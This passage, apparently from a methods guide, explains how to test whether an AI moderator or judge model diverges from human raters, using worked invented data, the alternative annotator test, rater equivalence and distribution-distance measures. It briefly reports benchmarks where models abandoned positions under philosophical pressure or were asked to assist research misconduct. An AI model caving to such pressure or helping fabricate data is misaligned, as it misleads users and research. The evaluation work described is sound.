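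This model matches the majority verdict on 97 of the 100 posts, while two raters picked at random agree on 90.7%. This gap doesn't show that the model is better than people, because a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's, which may be a dissenting one. A rater also does better against a majority, matching the majority of the other nine on 94% of posts.

| Compared with | A rater | The model |
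|---|---|---|
| One other rater | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| The majority of the other nine raters | 94.0% | 97.0% |

Either row is a fair comparison, but comparing 97% with 90.7% takes one number from each row, which can reverse the conclusion. A model that made eight plain errors instead of three would match the majority on 92% of posts, which still looks better than 90.7%. Yet that model does worse than a rater in both rows, scoring 92% to the rater's 94% in one and 86% to the rater's 90.7% in the other. Resnick and colleagues warn against this mistake and insist that the model and the people it is compared with be scored against the same evaluation panel.

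The majority has to exclude the rater under test, because otherwise that rater's own vote helps decide the answer. Excluding the rater makes no difference for the invented posts, but it matters in small panels. When three people split two to one, two of them match the majority only because their own votes were counted in it.

The model passes both fair comparisons even though it accepts three gross insults. Each rater dissents from the majority on six contested posts on average, while the model never does, which gives it a six-point advantage when verdicts are compared with the majority. When verdicts are compared with those of single raters, always siding with the majority gives the model a 3.3-point advantage, which offsets three plain errors but not four. Average agreement treats a missed insult and a reasonable dissent as the same loss, so the evaluator also has to look at clear and contested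 posts separately.

Pooling the raters can even let a model pass when it falls short of the human baseline within every group. Suppose again that the dissenters are always the three longtime members, so that raters in the same group never disagree. The model agrees with the newcomers on 97% of posts and with the longtime members on 77%, while people agree with others in their own group on 100%. The model still passes overall, with 91.0% against 90.7%, because disagreement between the groups lowers the pooled figure for people.

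### The alternative annotator test

These comparisons don't account for chance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model can replace human raters. They recommend at least three raters, because with two the test only shows which one the model resembles more.

The evaluator sets one rater aside. For each post, they calculate the share of the remaining raters who agree with the model and the share who agree with the excluded rater. Whichever has the higher share wins the post, and a tie counts as a win for both. The result below is for one of the ten invented raters, assuming that all raters dissent equally often.

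| Posts | Others who agree with the model | Others who agree with the rater | Success for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 clear posts the model gets right | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | Both |
| 3 insults the model accepts | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 | The rater |
| 14 contested posts on which the rater joins the majority | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | Both |
| 6 contested posts on which the rater dissents | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 | The model |

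The model does at least as well as the rater on 97 of the 100 posts, and the rater does at least as well as the model on 94. Calderon and colleagues call these shares *advantage probabilities*, written here as *M* = 0.97 for the model and *H* = 0.94 for the rater. Both are high mainly because 91 of the posts are ties, which count towards both shares.

The test asks whether *M* is greater than *H* − ε. The allowance ε (epsilon) lets the model do slightly worse than a person and still pass, because it is cheaper and faster. To check that the result isn't due to chance, the evaluator gives each post a value *d*, which is 1 if only the rater succeeds, −1 if only the model does and 0 for a tie. The average of *d* is *H* − *M*, here −0.03. A paired t-test then uses

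*t* = (average of *d* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* and *n* is the number of posts. A strongly negative *t* favors the model. In the example *s* is 0.3, so the denominator is 0.03.

With ε at 0, *t* is −1.0 and the p-value is 0.16, so the model's lead over this rater could easily be luck. With ε at 0.1, *t* is −4.3 and the p-value is about 0.00002.

The evaluator repeats this for every rater, which creates a new problem: with ten tests, the model may beat someone by chance. The tests also depend on one another, since each rater belongs to the comparison group for the other nine. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all the wins, usually to 5%. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with

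(*i*/*m*) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*).

For ten raters, these limits rise from 0.0017 to 0.017. The evaluator finds the last p-value within its limit and counts that test and all those before it as wins for the model. The share of raters beaten is the *winning rate*, and the model passes if this rate is at least 0.5.

In the example, all ten raters have the same p-value, so the winning rate is 0 with no allowance and 1 with an allowance of 0.1. If the same three raters always dissent, each disagrees with the majority on 20 posts, so the model beats those three even without an allowance. Its winning rate is then 0.3, which still fails the test, and an allowance of 0.1 again raises it to 1.

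A winning rate is harder to distort than an average. Calderon and colleagues imagine an exam on which a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The score of 20 pulls the human average down to 60, so the model beats the average but only one of the three people.

### What the allowance lets through

The result in the example depends on the choice of ε, so that choice needs a good reason. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, since replacing an expert saves the most money. That makes sense for a researcher who needs thousands of labels, but the cost of a moderator doesn't affect whether a model misreads the rule. An evaluator looking for excess divergence should set ε according to the harm extra mistakes would do, or leave it at 0.

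When ε is 0.1 and dissent is spread evenly, even the earlier model that misses seven of the 20 obvious insults beats all ten raters. Yet its disagreement with them is well above the human baseline.

The problem is worse when violations are rare. Suppose all ten raters on a forum accept the same 95 of 100 posts and flag the other five. A model that accepts everything ties with every rater on 95 posts, so *M* is 0.95 and *H* is 1. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is 0.012, which is within the limit when it is the same for all ten raters. The model passes with a perfect winning rate but catches none of the five violations.

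Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose weighting each post by the inverse of how common its majority verdict is, so that the five violations together count as much as the 95 harmless posts. *M* then falls to 0.5 while *H* stays at 1, and the model fails. Violations are a small fraction of posts on most forums, so the weighted version should be the default there.

The test also favors models that follow the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that when verdicts are categories, the best possible model is one that always gives the majority verdict. Such a model would have an advantage probability of 1 against every rater, even if it never expressed the considered view of a large minority. For subjective tasks, they suggest giving more weight to certain raters, or to posts that even one person flagged. The test can't determine those weights, because they depend on a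 decision about whose judgment should count.

If a policy team has authority over the rule, the evaluator can instead test whether the model or an ordinary moderator better matches one expert's verdicts. The result depends heavily on the moderator, since almost any model can do better than someone who hasn't read the policy.

### Results on ten data sets

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten data sets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without examples in the prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the ten. With four worked examples, at least one model passed on a ninth. Current models would probably do better, but these results illustrate how the test works.

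How often a model matched the majority vote was a poor guide to whether it passed. When crowd workers chose among 16 relationships between two words, GPT-4o matched the majority only 38% of the time but still passed. When experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the experts. The pass mark was much lower on the first task because the crowd workers agreed with one another on just 33% of items, compared with 66% for the experts. The experts had also rated only 82 items each on average, which made it harder to establish that the model had beaten any of them.

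Ties may also have helped with the 16 relationships. If the model, the excluded rater and the remaining raters all choose different answers, the model and the excluded rater both get credit because neither agrees with anyone. In the researchers' simulations, adding categories made the test easier to pass when raters were unreliable. They recommend always publishing how well the raters agreed, and using an ε of 0.1 or less when agreement is low.

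Results also varied within a task. When experts assessed chatbot replies to questions from queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the ten qualities, often ones that required emotional intelligence or understanding context. A forum with several rules should therefore test each rule separately, since a model can handle spam well and insults badly.

Passing also depended on the amount of data. For the word relationships, GPT-4o's winning rate was 0.5 on the full data but averaged 0.17 on samples of 100 items with three raters. A model may therefore fail only because the sample was small. For choosing between models, Calderon and colleagues prefer the average of *M* over all raters, which doesn't depend on ε or grow with the sample. On tasks with categories, this average ranked models in almost the same order as plain accuracy did.

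### How many people the model is worth

Resnick and colleagues express a model's performance as a number of human raters instead of a pass or fail. The evaluator forms panels of one or more raters, combines each panel's verdicts and measures how well the combined verdict predicts that of a rater outside the panel. Plotting this score against panel size gives a *power curve*. The model's *rater equivalence* is the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's own score.

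In the invented data, with a majority vote and a coin toss for ties, the curve looks like this.

| Raters on the panel | Agreement with a rater outside the panel |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 90.7% |
| 3 or 4 | 91.3% |
| 5 or 6 | 92.3% |
| 7 or more | 94.0% |

A second rater does not raise a panel's score, because the coin toss picks one of the two verdicts whenever the raters disagree. The model that accepts three insults scores 91.0%, halfway between the scores of a panel of two and a panel of three, so its rater equivalence is 2.5. Without those three errors it would score 94.0% and equal a panel of seven. Rater equivalence is more sensitive to the errors than a pass-or-fail result would be, but a manager who hears that a model is "worth two and a half moderators" is unlikely to suspect that it accepts obvious insults.

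As a case study, Resnick and colleagues reexamined the Wikipedia classifier built by Wulczyn and colleagues. Wulczyn's team had found that it outperformed groups of three workers but not groups of five. Resnick's team used 2,000 comments, each labelled by at least ten people. Because the classifier gives a probability that a comment is a personal attack, they scored it with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

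The method also requires a probability from each panel. It calculates this from how often the next rater voted "attack" on other comments with the same votes. If two votes for "attack" and one against were followed by another vote for "attack" on 90% of other comments, the panel's forecast is 0.9.

The classifier originally had a rater equivalence of 4.24, which rose to 7.63 after the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match how often people saw an attack. Much of the increase came from better calibration, because the adjustment barely changed how well the classifier ranked comments from harmless to abusive. The result is also imprecise because the power curve is nearly flat at that point, so a small change in score shifts the estimate by several raters.

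Resnick and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and the original one to two choices. They scored against one rater at a time instead of a ten-person majority, and they sampled comments at random, while the original sample contained extra comments from blocked users.

A poor way of combining raters' votes can make a model look better than it is. In another of their case studies, Reddit's vote totals predicted which of two images people would prefer about as well as 2.39 raters. When the researchers instead used the raw share of votes as the panel's forecast, the figure rose to 11.41. It rose only because small panels' forecasts got worse, since a panel of one always forecast with complete certainty.

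### Finding no difference is not showing equivalence

A small enough test will miss almost any difference between a model's agreement and the human baseline. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that a model is as good as a person just because they found no statistically significant difference, though they often do.

Suppose a forum tests a model on 50 posts. One rater matches the majority of the other raters on 48 posts, and the model matches that majority on 44. The model is wrong on six posts the rater got right, and the rater is wrong on two the model got right. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.16), but the 90% confidence interval for the model's shortfall runs from about −1 to 17 percentage points. The data are compatible with a model that does slightly better than the rater and with one that gets about one more post in six wrong than the rater does.

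*Equivalence testing* assumes that the difference is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and then uses two one-sided tests to try to rule out a true difference at least that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of five points, the model tested on 50 posts fails because its shortfall could be 17 points.

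A forum usually won't mind if the model agrees with people more than they agree with one another, so it may need only the half of the test that rules out a model much worse than a person. Statisticians call this half a non-inferiority test. The alternative annotator test is also a non-inferiority test when ε is above 0, and ε is its margin.

This explains how Calderon and colleagues can recommend samples of only 50 to 100 items. Suppose the model and a rater are equally good and differ on 9% of posts, as in the invented data. The forum then needs about 56 posts for an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point shortfall against that rater, and about 620 for the same chance of ruling out a three-point shortfall. A forum that considers three missed insults in every 100 posts unacceptable needs the larger sample.

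Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because anyone who has seen an interval that ends at 7.8 points can find reasons to accept a margin of eight.

### Judges of norms tested in 2026

Several recent benchmarks use a language model to judge whether other models follow a norm, and report how well people agreed on the same kind of case.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) asked 16 models for help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each response complied or refused, and three people independently labelled 997 of the responses. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 and 50 people recruited online rate how well responses conformed to written principles. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether a model abandoned its position when a user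 challenged it with philosophical arguments.

| Benchmark | Measure | People with people | Judge model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meguimtsop and colleagues, all responses | Cohen's kappa, by pair | 0.852 to 0.894 | 0.804 to 0.922 |
| Bell and colleagues, first set of principles | Agreement on violations | 85% | 89% |
| Bell and colleagues, second set of principles | Agreement on violations | 80% | 81% |
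| Au and Noronha, 30 shared items | Cohen's kappa | 0.395 | 0.405 to 0.469 |

Each of these rows compares agreement between the judge and one person with agreement between two people. The two are about equally high in every row, but the details are less reassuring.

Meguimtsop and colleagues emphasize a kappa of 0.857 between GPT-5.5 and the majority of the three people. This is slightly below the average of 0.879 for pairs of people, even though agreeing with a majority is normally easier. The researchers had worded each request in several ways, from openly dishonest to disguised as ordinary research advice. The shortfall is concentrated in the requests they call "covert", such as asking how to write up an unfinished experiment without weakening the paper's story. For these requests, pairs of people agreed on about 85% of responses, while GPT-5.5 matched the human majority on only 78% and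 Claude Opus 4.7 on 77%.

On those covert requests, the two judge models agreed with each other 92% of the time. They seem to share a standard that differs from the people's. They may have noticed something the three people missed, but their agreement isn't independent evidence that either is right. This difference is hard to see in the overall kappa because the judges did very well on other wordings, including the most heavily disguised one. Those requests asked for a specific product, such as a finished table, which may have made it easier to see whether the model had complied.

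The *Reflect* figures are raw agreement, which can be high by chance when violations are rare. In the main experiments with the first set of principles, the judge found violations in 2 to 17% of its ratings. If two people marked one rating in ten as a violation at random, they would agree 82% of the time, close to the 85% that the human raters reached. The comparison also depends on the scale. For the first set of principles, the judge agreed with people about violations more often than people agreed with one another. On the original five-point scale, however, it differed from people by an average of 1.03 points, slightly more than the 0.94 points by which they differed from one another. For the second set, the judge's average difference from people was 0.71 points, much smaller than the 1.09 points between people.

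In *EUDAIMONIA*, members of the research group checked the judge, and they may have shared an understanding of the rules that outsiders lack. Replacing the judge with either of two models from other companies barely changed the ranking of the chatbots, which makes it less likely that the judge was favoring its own company's products. But models can agree closely with one another while differing from people, as they did on the covert requests.

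### Passing a low baseline

Au and Noronha's judge did at least as well as a person on the 30 items that two people both labelled, but those two people agreed on only 21 of them. The kappa between them was 0.395, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.7. True human agreement could therefore be barely above chance, or high enough that the judge would fall well short of it.

Even if 0.395 were exact, passing would prove little. If every response had one right label and people made independent mistakes, two people who agree 70% of the time would each be wrong on about 18% of items. A judge could make just as many mistakes and still match them. If the disagreement instead reflects uncertainty about what counts as giving in, many responses may have no right label, and matching people would only show that the judge draws an uncertain line in a similar place.

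Au and Noronha favor that explanation. On a larger sample of 152 items, the judge agreed with a human label on 77.6%, and most disagreements were about whether a model had given in partly or not at all. The two labels were split between a firm position and a complete surrender in only 2.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the judge rarely makes gross errors, and it is more informative than the comparison with the baseline.

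How much this matters depends on what the verdicts are for. By the judge's verdicts, one model gave in on 23% of the questions and another on 87%, a difference too large for borderline cases to explain. But Llama 3.3 70B's 61% and Mistral Small 3.1's 56% are only five questions apart out of 90. Since the judge disagrees with people on more than a fifth of items, that gap doesn't show which model gives in less. Similarly, if a forum's raters agree only 70% of the time, the people running it should find out why before they count it as a success that a model does as well as the raters. If the cause is the rule or the raters' training, they should rewrite the rule or retrain the raters.

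## Comparing the whole distribution of verdicts

On each contested post in the invented data set, seven raters answer "violation" and three answer "no violation". A model that always answers "violation" does well on single-verdict comparisons such as the alternative annotator test, but it never gives the verdict that three of the ten raters give. Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is meant to replace.

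### One rater or a whole population

A moderator gives one verdict per post, and it isn't a problem if they would give the same verdict on that post every time. The same is true of a model doing a moderator's job. To support the claim that the model's verdicts are as acceptable as a person's, the evaluator only has to compare single verdicts.

Other claims are about people as a group. A forum might use a model to predict what share of its users would find a post insulting, to find posts that would divide them, or to simulate a survey. For these uses, the spread of the model's verdicts on each post has to match the spread among people, so a firm "violation" is a poor answer even if most people agree with it.

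The two roles are harder to separate when one model replaces a whole team. A moderator picked at random from the invented pool would remove 34 of the 100 posts on average, while the firm model removes 40. Most raters would support each of the six extra removals, but a contested post loses its three-in-ten chance of staying up. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, raise the same concern about assistants that advise millions of people and always take the same side of a question that divides them. They treat a mismatch with the range of human opinion as a diagnostic and leave open what a model should do about it, without concluding that an assistant should pick its advice at random from that range.

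### How agreement can hide a difference

Suppose a share *p* of people answer "violation" on a post, and the model does so in a share *q* of repeated runs. Two people disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two runs of the model with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and a person and a run with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two within-group figures from the last one gives

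[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*p* − *q*)².

The result is zero only if the two shares are equal. With more than two possible verdicts, the same subtraction gives half the sum of the squared differences between the shares.

For the firm model on a contested post, *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 1. The model disagrees with a person 30% of the time, while two people disagree with each other 42% of the time. (The earlier figure of 46.7% came from pairing ten raters; 42% is the rate for a large population with the same split.) The usual comparison with the human baseline therefore shows no excess divergence. But the model's runs never disagree with one another, so the average within-group disagreement is 21%, the mean of 42% and 0%. The model's disagreement with people exceeds that average by 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, or 0.3².

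A model that matched people exactly, with *q* at 0.7, would disagree with them 42% of the time and look worse than the firm model. When most people answer "violation", the model disagrees with them steadily less as *q* rises to 1, so single-verdict comparisons favor models that follow the majority.

The evaluator has to compare the shares post by post. A model that always answers "violation" on 14 of the contested posts and "no violation" on the other six finds 34 violations overall, as many as the average rater. But its share of "violation" verdicts differs from people's by 0.3 on the 14 posts and by 0.7 on the six, an average of 0.42, which is a larger gap than that of the model that calls every contested post a violation.

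### Measures of distance

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. With two verdicts, it is the gap between *p* and *q*. Some researchers leave out the halving and call the result Manhattan distance.

Several other measures build on *entropy*, which expresses how divided people are. If *h* is the share of people who give a verdict, entropy is the sum of −*h* log₂ *h* over all verdicts. It is 0 when everyone agrees, 1 bit when two verdicts split evenly, and 0.88 bits for a seven-to-three split. *Cross-entropy* is the sum of −*h* log₂ *m*, where *m* is the model's share for the same verdict. *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is cross-entropy minus the human entropy, so it is zero when the human and model distributions match. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the mean of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their average.

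Here are four models on a post that 70% of people call a violation.

| Share of runs that answer "violation" | 100% | 99% | 70% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with one person | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| (*p* − *q*)² | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (bits) | infinite | 1.12 | 0 | 0.27 |
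| Cross-entropy (bits) | infinite | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.15 |

Total variation distance is the easiest to explain to a forum's staff, but it gives the same score to a model that exaggerates the majority by putting it at 100% and one that reverses it by putting it at 40%. It should therefore appear next to a count of how often the model's most common verdict differs from the majority's.

Kullback–Leibler divergence and cross-entropy heavily penalize a model for almost never giving a verdict that some people give. They become infinite if the model never gives it, even if only one person did, by mistake. A model can easily miss a verdict this way when an evaluator runs it only 20 times. A common fix is to replace zeros with a small number, but the choice of number can then dominate the score, since lowering the model's "no violation" share from 1% to 0.1% adds almost one bit. Cross-entropy also depends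 on how divided people are. A perfect model scores 0.88 on this post and 0 on a unanimous one, so scores from different data sets aren't comparable.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, but papers report it in different units. The firm model's divergence is 0.17 bits, or 0.12 with natural logarithms. The square root of the value in bits, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.41.

If the answers have an order, *Wasserstein distance* also takes into account how far apart they are. It is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose a form offers "violation", "the rule supports either verdict" and "no violation", in that order and one step apart. 70% of people choose "violation", and a model always does. If the other 30% of people all choose the middle answer, the distance is 0.3. If they all choose "no violation", it is 0.6, although total variation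 distance is 0.3 in both cases. Reducing ordered ratings to one number per item loses this information and can be arbitrary. In one example in *Beyond correlation* (2024), the correlation between people and a model was 0.49 or 0.60, depending on how the researchers averaged the ratings.

*Entropy correlation* measures whether the model's verdicts are more divided on the posts that divide people. The evaluator computes the entropy of people's verdicts and of the model's verdicts on each post, then correlates the two. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) recommends the measure because it captures which items are ambiguous regardless of the exact probabilities. That is enough for a forum that wants to send divisive posts to a person. But on the invented data, a model that answers "violation" on 30% of runs where people do so 70% of the time has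 a perfect entropy correlation, because both splits have the same entropy. The correlation is undefined for a model that gives the same verdict on a post in every run.

Researchers' preferred measures have changed over time, as shown by the LeWiDi ("Learning With Disagreements") competitions, in which teams build systems that predict how people's labels will vary. The first competition, in 2021, scored systems both against a single gold label and by cross-entropy with the label distribution. The second, in 2023, made cross-entropy the main measure. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, explain that the third dropped cross-entropy because Rizzi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that it behaves counterintuitively. The organizers now use Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale. A second task asks systems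 to predict each annotator's own label, which tests whether a system can predict who dissents as well as how many people do. The three best systems in the distribution task all predicted individual labels first and then added up the results.

### Calibration against the majority

A model can also state a probability with each verdict, and developers often check whether these probabilities are *calibrated*. Verdicts that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. The usual score, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence. This score works for weather forecasts, where it either rains or it doesn't. But when the majority label defines the correct verdict, a model whose probabilities accurately reflect people's views scores poorly.

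On each contested post, such a model would predict "violation" with 70% confidence. The majority label is "violation" on all 20 of these posts, so the model is always right and its confidence is 30 points too low. Over all 100 posts, its calibration error is 0.06. A model that assigns 100% confidence to the majority verdict on every post has an error of zero.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, found the same problem in ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people for whether one sentence follows from the other. On one part of the collection, an "oracle" whose predictions were the exact human shares had a calibration error of 0.25, while the language model RoBERTa had 0.14. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme by the same rule.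 RoBERTa's calibration error fell to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction reduced the worst mismatches but made some nearly exact predictions worse. Baan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the distance on each item and examining the distribution of these distances.

### The noise floor

Even a perfect model wouldn't have a measured distance of zero, because a sample of raters rarely has exactly the same split as its population. The *noise floor* is the difference expected between two samples of raters drawn from the same population. For two verdicts, the average gap between samples of *n* and *m* people is roughly

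0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*)).

If 70% of users would call a post a violation, the share of "violation" verdicts differs by about 0.16 on average between two samples of ten verdicts, and by about 0.05 between two samples of 100. Running the model thousands of times removes only the model's part of this noise. With ten raters, even a model that predicted the true share exactly would differ from the observed share by more than 0.1 on average.

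In one 2025 LeWiDi data set, about five people judged whether each reply was ironic. The winning system had a Manhattan distance of 0.422, which means its predicted share of "ironic" verdicts was off by 0.21 on average. Always predicting the most frequent distribution in the training data gave an error of 0.26. But if 30% of a large population would call a reply ironic, a system that predicted exactly 30% would still miss the share among five raters by about 0.17 on average. Many replies are less divisive than that, so the unavoidable error is smaller, but the winner may still have been much closer to perfect than its score suggests.

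Evaluators can also estimate the floor from the labels they already have. A *split-half baseline* divides the raters at random into two groups, measures the distance between the groups, and repeats this many times. Splitting the ten invented raters into fives gives an average gap of 0.27 on the contested posts. The firm model's average gap from each group of five is barely larger, at 0.30. Comparing the 0.27 with the model's distance from a larger group would be a mistake, because smaller groups are noisier. As with bootstrapping, the evaluator should keep each rater's verdicts together. If the same three people always dissent, some splits put all three in one group, and the gap is then 0.6 on every contested post.

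Two further calculations show that the firm model differs from people. The first keeps the direction of each gap. The differences between random halves are positive in some splits and negative in others, so they cancel out over many splits, while the model's share is too high on all 20 contested posts. The second estimates (*p* − *q*)² from pairs of verdicts, never pairing a rater with themselves. On a contested post this gives 0.30 − 0.467/2 = 0.067, which is lower than 0.09 because it excludes the noise from having only ten raters. If the model matched the population, this estimate would average zero over many samples.

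Baan and colleagues estimated the lowest error a classifier could realistically achieve on ChaosNLI by drawing 20 of the 100 human votes on each item and treating them as a classifier's prediction. Two such samples had almost identical error distributions, while RoBERTa had far more large errors, with or without temperature scaling. The comparison slightly favors the human samples because their 20 votes are among the 100 used as the reference, but the difference is much too large for this overlap to explain.

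### Cross-replication reliability

*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) offers another way to allow for disagreement within each group. It tests whether a second group of raters reproduced the first group's labels. Its *cross-kappa*, like the cross-group score in the group association index, compares only raters from different groups. The paper then normalizes cross-kappa by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal agreement scores.

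Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the emotions on faces in videos. For "awe", cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was only 0.12, so the normalized score was a fairly high 0.69. Raters disagreed about awe almost as much within each city as between the two. For "contentment", agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur but about zero between them, so each city had a consistent standard that the other didn't share.

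An evaluator can treat a model's repeated runs as one of the groups. In the invented data, with dissent spread evenly, cross-kappa between people and the firm model is 0.87. Internal agreement is 0.79 for people and 1 for the model, so the normalized score is 0.87 / √0.79 = 0.98. The model gets this near-perfect score even though it never expresses the minority view. Wong and colleagues found that normalized scores behave almost exactly like a noise-corrected correlation between the two groups' average ratings. A high score therefore means the model and people rank the posts in a similar order, and the evaluator still needs a distance to check whether the shares match.

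### Where the model's distribution comes from

People's verdicts vary because the people differ. A model's verdicts vary for other reasons, and the result depends on how the evaluator obtains them.

*Repeated sampling* means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. It shows what users would encounter if the evaluator uses the forum's settings. Varied answers aren't necessarily humanlike. A model that chose between two verdicts at random with equal odds would have a gap of 0.2 on the contested posts, smaller than the firm model's 0.3, but it would be useless on the clear ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 and GPT models were more certain than people about moral questions, even where their preferences differed from the human consensus. Some other models were less decisive, but they agreed with people so rarely that their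 indecision looked like random noise. Evaluators should therefore report the gap separately for clear and contested posts.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, including the letters of the answer options. If the provider makes them available, a single run gives a whole distribution over the answers. When a model reasons at length before answering, these probabilities describe its certainty after one line of reasoning, and another run may reach a different verdict.

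*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured these probabilities in seven open reasoning models on three ChaosNLI tasks. After reasoning, Jensen–Shannon divergence from the distribution of people's answers was lower in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and task, although on one task accuracy fell for five of the seven models. The researchers then gave each model reasoning text written by other models. On the task where accuracy had fallen, the text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but less than 9% of the variation in divergence, most of which depended on which model was answering. Reasoning seems to determine the top answer, while the spread of the remaining probability depends mostly on the model, so giving a model more time to reason is unlikely to make its spread match people's.

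An evaluator can also ask the model to state what percentage of people would give each verdict. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared this with repeated sampling in 120 settings, using models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Stated percentages predicted human disagreement significantly better, while sampling was better at finding the majority label. A forum that wants to forecast its users' opinions should ask the model for percentages directly. But a model can forecast a seven-to-three split correctly and still answer "violation" every time, so the forecast doesn't describe its behavior as a moderator.

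A *panel of models* takes one verdict from each of several models. The spread of these verdicts describes the panel as a whole, so it can't show how much any one model's verdicts vary. The models may also tend toward the same verdict. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families, and on average at least 83% of the answers agreed, even on questions that split people evenly.

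### Moral judgments from Reddit and newer tests

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared human and model verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The data set has 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then took the absolute difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts.

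The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and larger for the others. A panel drawn from all ten models had the smallest gap, 0.22. Assigning the models ages and genders typical of the forum didn't help. The gap was small where people agreed, but on the most evenly divided dilemmas it rose to about 0.3 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models. Two samples of 32 people would differ by about 0.10 on those dilemmas, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the gap. The largest possible gap on an even split is 0.5, which a model reaches by giving the same verdict every time.

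Russo and colleagues reduced the panel's overall gap from 0.22 to 0.08 by prompting models with moral values people often mention when discussing similar topics. For divisive dilemmas, they report a drop from 0.31 to 0.05. Because 0.05 is lower than the difference expected between two groups of people, someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on that result.

People judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to make them harder to recognize from training data. In a check with human readers, the rewriting preserved most of the content, but a small change of tone could affect the verdict in a close case. The commenters came from one English-language forum, chose to take part, and could read one another's replies, so their split may not resemble the public's. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, are also well behind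 current ones.

Newer tests don't suggest the problem has gone away. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested 25 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, on 2,262 requests for advice, such as whether to admit fear to a worried team. Ten people chose between two actions for each request, and each model answered 20 times. Where people were evenly divided, the gap for many models was close to the maximum of 0.5, and on average more than 90% of a model's answers recommended the same action. The prompt required models to commit to one action, which rules out hedging, but a model could still choose differently on another run. Ten raters also give an imprecise estimate of how people divide, since a population that splits 70 to 30 will produce a five-to-five sample about one time in ten. That could account for a gap of 0.2 on some requests, but not for gaps near 0.5 across so many.

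*Fair Like Us?* (2026), a study of judgments about dividing goods fairly, found that models matched individual people's answers 55 to 67% of the time. The large reasoning models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, did worse than some much smaller ones. These percentages can't show which model has the most humanlike spread of answers, because a model that matched people's spread perfectly would often disagree with individuals. As in the other studies, the models came closest to people where people agreed with one another.

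However, models can differ from people even when people agree with each other. When eight of Taubenfeld and colleagues' ten raters preferred the same action, even the large models leaned towards the other one in roughly 15 to 20% of cases. One model advised a user to book a trip in the last five minutes of a sale, before checking their savings or work schedule, although all ten raters would have waited. Such answers count against a model in either role, since they match neither a typical person nor the population.

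## Finding what causes the excess

A model may disagree with raters more than they disagree with one another because it misreads the rule, applies it more strictly than they do, or lacks context that they had. To find out which, the evaluator has to look at where the extra disagreement occurs, starting with whether it is on posts that raters agree about or posts they disagree about.

### Sorting posts without circularity

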